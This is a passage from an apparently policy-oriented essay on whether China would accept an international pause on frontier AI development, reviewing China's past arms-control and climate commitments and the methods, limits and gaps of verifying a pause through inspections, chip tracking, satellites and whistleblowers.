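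At the start of 2026, China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420, according to a Swedish research institute's figures reported in UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. China argues that the countries with the largest arsenals have a special duty to cut theirs first. In August 2025, Guo Jiakun also cited China's different security situation and its policy of never using nuclear weapons first (The Telegraph India's *China says trilateral nuclear disarmament talks with US, Russia 'unreasonable'*).

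The argument from numbers is reasonable, but it does not seem to be the whole explanation. In 2006 the United States had close to 10,000 warheads and China between 100 and 200, a ratio of at least 50 to 1. The ratio is now about 8 to 1, but American cuts have not persuaded China to join talks, and it has built hundreds of new missile silos in the meantime. China has also never named a realistic number at which it would join. It seems to want a bigger arsenal before it accepts a cap, though it could be planning to bargain later from a stronger position, as the Soviet Union did before 1972.

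It is unclear how large China's nuclear arsenal will become. A State Department official told the Geneva conference that China might reach parity within four or five years (Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026)). The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) projects about 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030, a fifth of the present American total. That is also fewer than the 1,550 deployed warheads New START allowed the United States and Russia each.

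New START expired on 5 February 2026. In Geneva that month, the Chinese ambassador called three-way talks "not fair, reasonable or realistic". In April, an American official said that Washington had sent Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and testing. However, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that diplomats said they could not confirm any written proposal.

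Trump raised "denuclearization" with Xi in Beijing in May and reported "a very positive response", but the Chinese foreign minister's account of the visit did not mention nuclear arms. In October Trump said he was discussing the subject with China and Russia. The next day Mao Ning replied that asking China to join disarmament talks "at this stage" was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, according to the Singaporean newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao*. Trump has described China's nuclear position unreliably, which is a reason to doubt his claim that Beijing also wants to leave AI alone.

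Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no date and did not mention cutting arsenals (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026) reported that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds the next day for expecting negotiations soon. At the summit Xi again called for the destruction of all nuclear weapons, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Zhou Enlai asked for the same thing in 1963, and China has since built the world's third-largest arsenal. Chinese statements that AI should always remain under human control deserve similar caution.

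Talks about smaller steps have been fragile. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear weapons in November 2023, their first such meeting in nearly five years (Kuramitsu 2023, *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*). In July 2024, Beijing broke off the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. It could easily do the same with an AI dialogue.

China sometimes takes steps that it has refused to commit to. It has rejected calls to commit to new agreements on announcing missile launches in advance, but it warned the United States before test launches into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. The same article suggests that China might accept a voluntary ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the old New START limit, because it would be unlikely to exceed the ceiling even if it loaded all its launchers.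 A shared ceiling on AI capability that left China some room to grow would appeal to it for the same reason.

### Climate

At the Copenhagen conference in December 2009, China refused any binding limit on its emissions and resisted international checks on its voluntary targets. According to Mark Lynas, who was advising the Maldives, its negotiators even insisted on removing a target that rich countries had set for themselves. China argued, much as it had on nuclear weapons, that the countries that had polluted most should act first.

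In a surprise joint announcement on 12 November 2014, Xi said China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, and Obama promised to cut American emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. The two governments had negotiated in private for months, and anyone relying on public statements that October would still have thought China was unwilling to name a peak year.

Over those five years, smog in Chinese cities had become a political problem, growth had begun to slow, and Chinese companies had come to dominate the making of solar panels. The new proposal also let each country choose its own target, gave no outside body the power to punish a country for missing it, and allowed China to go on increasing its emissions for another 16 years. China's emissions rose by more than a fifth over the next decade and seem to have levelled off since about 2024.

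China kept its target when Trump took the United States out of the Paris climate agreement, which suggests that it was acting more on its own interests than on a bargain with the United States. An AI pause would be different, because China could gain an advantage by continuing alone. The climate case still shows that Xi can accept a limit, and that Beijing's position can change substantially in private before that becomes public.

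### What China had when it accepted limits

| Limit | What China already had | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric tests, ended 1980 | A hydrogen bomb and more than 20 such tests | Test underground |
| NPT, 1992 | A nuclear arsenal | Enlarge the arsenal |
| Full test ban, 1996 | Data from 45 tests | Build more warheads of tested types |
| Chemical weapons ban, 1997 | A nuclear deterrent | Make chemicals for industry, under inspection |
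| Export pledges, 1992–2000 | Its own missiles and bombs | Arm itself |
| Cyber theft, 2015 | A large modern industry | Spy on governments |
| Emissions, 2014 | The world's largest manufacturing sector | Emit more until about 2030 |

China usually secured the capability it most wanted before it accepted a limit. It does not seem to have required equality, since it had conducted less than a twentieth as many nuclear tests as the United States when it signed the test ban. A small arsenal that could survive an attack was enough to deter one, so Chinese leaders could accept staying behind.

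Whether there is a similar point at which China would have enough AI depends on what Beijing wants it for. Models such as Kimi K3 may already be nearly good enough for factories, hospitals and offices. But if China's leaders think a country with superintelligence could disarm every other country, they wouldn't feel safe with any amount of weaker AI.

Most of these limits were also easier to accept because many other countries had signed or were about to, or because Washington offered something in return. They rarely required China to let foreigners into sensitive military sites. The chemical weapons ban is the main exception, and China joined it when it had little use for the weapons.

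### Whether this record predicts what Xi would do

China accepted its most demanding arms limits between 1992 and 1997, under Jiang Zemin. Western governments had imposed sanctions after the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square, and China wanted foreign technology and membership of the World Trade Organization, so Washington had a great deal to offer. China's economy is now far larger, and its companies make most of what they once imported. Advanced chips are an exception, and perhaps the only inducement today comparable to those of the 1990s.

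Xi's own record is mixed. China had about 250 warheads when he took power and now has two and a half times as many. He put weapons on the Spratlys, and his officials broke off nuclear talks. But he accepted the climate target and the cyber agreement, and cyber intrusions stayed low for a time. He has signed no treaty limiting any major Chinese weapon.

Power in Beijing is also more concentrated than it was when the experts Johnston studied were working. Leaders discussed more among themselves then, and a diplomat who has come to favour restraint probably has less influence today. But a leader with few rivals can reverse himself quickly. Xi's government defended its "zero-COVID" restrictions for almost three years, then dropped most of them within weeks in December 2022.

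Someone forecasting Xi's response to an AI pause should therefore give the years since 2012 more weight than the 1990s. Judging by those years, he seems to resist caps on strategic weapons while China is building them, and to accept limits that he can present as his own choice. The nuclear dialogue promised in Shenzhen will be another test. If Chinese experts attend it regularly and keep attending after the next American arms sale to Taiwan, Beijing will have separated talks on a shared danger from its other disputes with Washington, which it failed to do in 2024.

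## Whether each side could check that the other had paused

China let foreign inspectors into its chemical plants, but inspectors checking an AI pause would have to examine data centres that both governments value highly. A government willing to pause may still be right to refuse a pause it can't check, because its rival could secretly continue development. In the assurance game, each side had to be more than two thirds sure that the other would pause, and a promise alone is unlikely to make Beijing or Washington that confident.

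### Inspections that reveal too much

Rivals could in principle check each other's compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom allow this because the inspectors would learn too much. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches it. An agreement needs enough openness to make cheating risky, but not so much that the watching state would gain by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it had learned. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 60% chance of detection would deter cheating. If any inspection with more than a 50% chance of detecting cheating also left the inspected state open to attack, no agreement would be possible. If better methods let inspectors reach 70% before they exposed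 too much, any level between 60% and 70% would work. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always find an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

Sometimes a state can check another's compliance without inspectors. The naval powers could limit battleships in 1922 because spies could count them. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain resisted inspections between the wars because it feared revealing its weaknesses.

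Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This fear was probably not his only reason, since he also wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. American intelligence agencies attributed the lack of evidence to skilful concealment, and the United States invaded in 2003. Still, the case suggests that a Chinese refusal to admit inspectors would be weak evidence that China planned to cheat.

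According to Coe and Vaynman, the conflict is worst when the banned activity is small, quick or easily mistaken for civilian work, when the site holds other secrets, and when the inspected state is secretive in general. A data centre that trains frontier models is large and slow to build, but from outside it looks the same whether its chips are being used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or plan air strikes. Inspectors who had to tell these uses apart might see a company's methods, its customers' data and its work for the army. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a related dilemma in which states want to restrain a military technology without limiting its valuable civilian uses.

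MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would require developers of medium-sized training runs to open all their code and data to inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each run in writing, though they couldn't take any data away. Anthropic, which accuses Chinese companies of copying Claude, would have to let Chinese officials check its training code.

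Congress has already resisted something similar. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow governments to refuse a short-notice "challenge" inspection, but the 1998 American law implementing the convention lets the president refuse one on grounds of national security. No government has ever requested such an inspection.

### What each method would catch

Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips they know about are doing only permitted work and that nobody has a large hidden stock of others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification that could do both. Three are technical: security features inside the chips that log their work, devices that read the data passing between chips, and external sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

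Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that using several together would compensate for the weaknesses of each. But they expect cheats could evade the technical layers until engineers have developed and tested them much more. The methods that rely on people could start sooner.

An earlier survey, "Verification Methods for International AI Agreements" (2024) by Akash Wasil and colleagues, covered many of the same tools. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten compare it with seven other proposals and find that the eight focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones.

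| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Does it exist yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of chip production and sales | New chips going to undeclared buyers | Chips already sold or smuggled | In pieces, with no international register |
| Satellites and power records | Undeclared sites above about 10 megawatts (MW) | Small or disguised sites, and what known sites compute | Yes, but power records need the host's help |
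| Training records that inspectors can re-run | False accounts of declared work | Undeclared chips | Designed, but unproven against a determined cheat |
| Chip features and attached devices | Banned work on monitored chips | Unmonitored chips | Some parts do |
| Resident inspectors and surprise visits | Undeclared equipment or work at sites they can enter | Sites they don't know about | For nuclear and chemical plants, not for AI |
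| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects that an insider will report | Small, loyal or frightened teams | Not for this purpose, but could begin quickly |
| National intelligence | Chip purchases, hiring, messages | Hard for outsiders to judge | Yes, but agencies can seldom show their evidence |

To check a training run, inspectors could have the developer save copies of the model at intervals. They would pick one interval at random and repeat that stretch of training on computers they trust. If the result matched the next saved copy, the developer's account would probably be true, but the same chips might also have done other work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, find that power readings are a weak guide to such hidden work on their own, but a much better one if inspectors can also re-run the declared work.

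Chip-making is easier to watch because so few companies do it. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. But Huawei's chips are made in China, where foreigners could track production only with Beijing's help. A register of new chips would also miss the millions already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They guess that further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

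Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW, roughly what 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw. It missed all four smaller sites. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government would struggle to hide 100,000 chips, but they can't rule it out. Intelligence agencies may do better than the software did in this one public test.

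Finding large data centres would help the United States more than China. American companies openly run many data centres big enough to train frontier models, so China would need to know what the chips inside them were doing, which satellites can't show. China could therefore reasonably insist on inspectors or monitoring devices inside American data centres, even if the United States was fairly content with satellites.

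Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check on researchers and their computers, including rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. An insider in a secret Chinese project would risk far more than one on Wall Street, so Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Even with these incentives, whistleblowing might work slowly, since the Soviet biological weapons programme ran for years before a defector revealed its size.

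### How many chips a hidden training run would need

The MIRI draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its 2024 model V3. An H100 chip can do 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, each H100 does about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day. A run of 10^24 operations would then take about 29,000 chip-days, or 325 chips running for 90 days. At 1 kilowatt per chip, those 325 chips would draw a third of a megawatt, and at the draft's price per chip they would cost about $10 million.

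Other proposals would allow runs of up to 10^27 operations. The same arithmetic gives these results:

| Operations in the run | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 325 | 0.3 MW | 3 days |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | 3 MW | 1 month |
| 10^26 | 32,500 | 33 MW | 10 months |
| 10^27 | 325,000 | 325 MW | 8 years |

Satellites would probably find an undisguised site that could do either of the two larger runs in 90 days, but would probably miss one built for the smaller runs. The six layers also would not cover a secret run at the MIRI limit, because Baker and colleagues consider only computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. A low limit is therefore much harder to check, though it is safer if everyone keeps to it.

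However, a hidden run of 10^24 operations wouldn't win a race today, because anyone can already download better models. To overtake a paused American company, a Chinese programme would need a run much closer to the frontier, with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It might be able to get them. Smugglers brought an estimated 140,000 chips into China in 2024, which would have been enough for four simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations if all the chips were as fast as H100s and one buyer held them.

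The MIRI draft would make each country declare every group of more than 16 H100 chips and move them all to monitored sites within 120 days. Sixteen chips would need five years to complete a banned training run. Someone could try to link 21 groups of 16 over the internet and finish in 90 days. The draft forbids this too, but inspectors could enforce the rule only if they found the chips.

### Efficiency gains, small experiments and published models

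The computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year, according to a trend that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a run that takes 32,500 chips today would take 10,800 in a year and 3,600 in two years, well below what satellites can reliably detect. The growing stocks of chips in Gan's model would further shorten the time to respond.

MIRI would therefore also ban research that makes frontier AI more efficient. If a ban slowed efficiency gains to, say, a factor of 1.3 a year, the hidden run would need more than 10,000 chips for over four years.

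Such a ban would be hard to enforce. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret programme would eventually have to test them at a scale that is easier to detect.

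Inspectors could also monitor the people able to advance frontier AI. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them, few enough to interview. This would seriously intrude on people who had done nothing wrong, and a government could use it to watch them for other reasons. It would also become less useful as AI systems took over more of the research, because a few people with hidden chips could then do the work of many.

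A side that cheated would get a head start from published models. The MIRI draft accepts that existing copies will stay in circulation, but limits further training of them to 10^23 operations. Thirty-three H100 chips could perform that many operations in 90 days. Any pause would probably have to allow modest improvements to the models that were public when it began.

### Enforcement inside China and the United States

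Beijing could sincerely agree to a pause while Chinese companies and provinces carried on. Local officials want the investment that AI companies bring, and regulators answer to Party leaders who may have other priorities. In 2016, officials in the city of Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air-pollution monitors to improve the readings, and a court later jailed several of them. By then, the central government had begun sending its own inspection teams to the provinces because it couldn't rely on local officials to report pollution honestly.

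China's ban on Bitcoin mining is a closer comparison, since miners also run large numbers of specialised chips around the clock. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had 46% of the world's mining in April 2021, just before the crackdown, and none in July. By January 2022 its share was back above 20%, apparently because many miners had carried on in secret. These estimates rely on internet addresses, which miners can disguise. Miners can scatter their machines, which is much harder with a large training run, but the episode still suggests a sincere order from Beijing would not be enough without inspections.

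Beijing has strong tools when it wants to use them, including control of the electricity grid and Party committees inside the main technology companies. Its civil nuclear regulators aren't independent of the Party, but they work with international inspectors. A pause agreement could require the same competence without requiring independence, and could allow joint Chinese and foreign teams to inspect data centres without warning the provincial government. But if China's leaders decided to cheat, the same control would help them hide it.

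The US government would probably need new laws to make private companies pause, and the companies could challenge those laws in court. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government might have to take over privately owned chips and compensate the owners. Journalists and lawsuits make a secret American project harder to sustain, but Chinese leaders would remember that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from the public for three years.

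### Threatening sabotage instead of relying on trust

In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals can restrain each other without trust. If one state tried to gain overwhelming power through AI, others would sabotage the attempt, perhaps by hacking its training runs and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. Each government should therefore expect such a bid to fail. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a reference to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. If they are right, a Chinese refusal to sign a pause would matter less, because fear of sabotage would hold both countries back anyway.

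But saboteurs have to find a project before they can wreck it, so they would miss much of what inspectors miss. The threat of sabotage could also make inspections harder to arrange. A register of data centres would also be a list of targets, and under Coe and Vaynman's theory, states will resist giving a rival that kind of information. Scher and colleagues say one advantage of their treaty is that chips gathered in known places are easier to disable. A government that feared an attack would have good reason to keep some of its chips elsewhere.

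Sabotage has delayed weapons programmes more often than it has ended them. The Stuxnet computer worm, usually attributed to the United States and Israel, broke about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in "Revisiting Osirak" (2011) that Saddam responded by starting a more determined, secret effort to build a bomb.

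China and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran and Iraq did not have. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so a government could mistake a fault for an attack and respond. I think the threat of attack would be more useful as a punishment for breaking a pause than as a replacement for one, because an agreement would at least define what counts as a violation.

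### Which pauses inspectors could check soonest

A halt on building large data centres would be the easiest pause to check, because satellites can monitor construction and neither country would have to let anyone inside. A shutdown of named training clusters would be nearly as easy to check, because inspectors could use power and heat readings to confirm that the machines were idle without seeing any code. But a shutdown would also stop companies from using those chips to serve customers. A construction halt would preserve the American lead in compute, so Beijing could object to it for reasons unrelated to checking.

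A limit of 10^26 or 10^27 operations per training run would let existing data centres keep serving customers and leave Chinese companies some room to grow. To check compliance, each country would need inspectors or monitoring devices inside the other's data centres. Inspectors could start work while engineers finished the devices. They would use training records to re-run the training, though they might miss a violation. Before any treaty exists, the outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit could test some of these methods at that company.

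Amodei has proposed that a company wait before using a new model to improve the next one. This would be harder to check, because inspectors would have to follow what the company did with the model internally. Checks on research bans, and on limits as low as MIRI's, would take the longest to develop and might never be reliable.

Beijing can fairly cite the difficulty of checking as a reason to refuse a ban on research. It would have a much weaker case for refusing a high limit on the size of training runs if Washington had offered to admit Chinese inspectors to American data centres. The same would be true of Washington if China offered to admit American inspectors.
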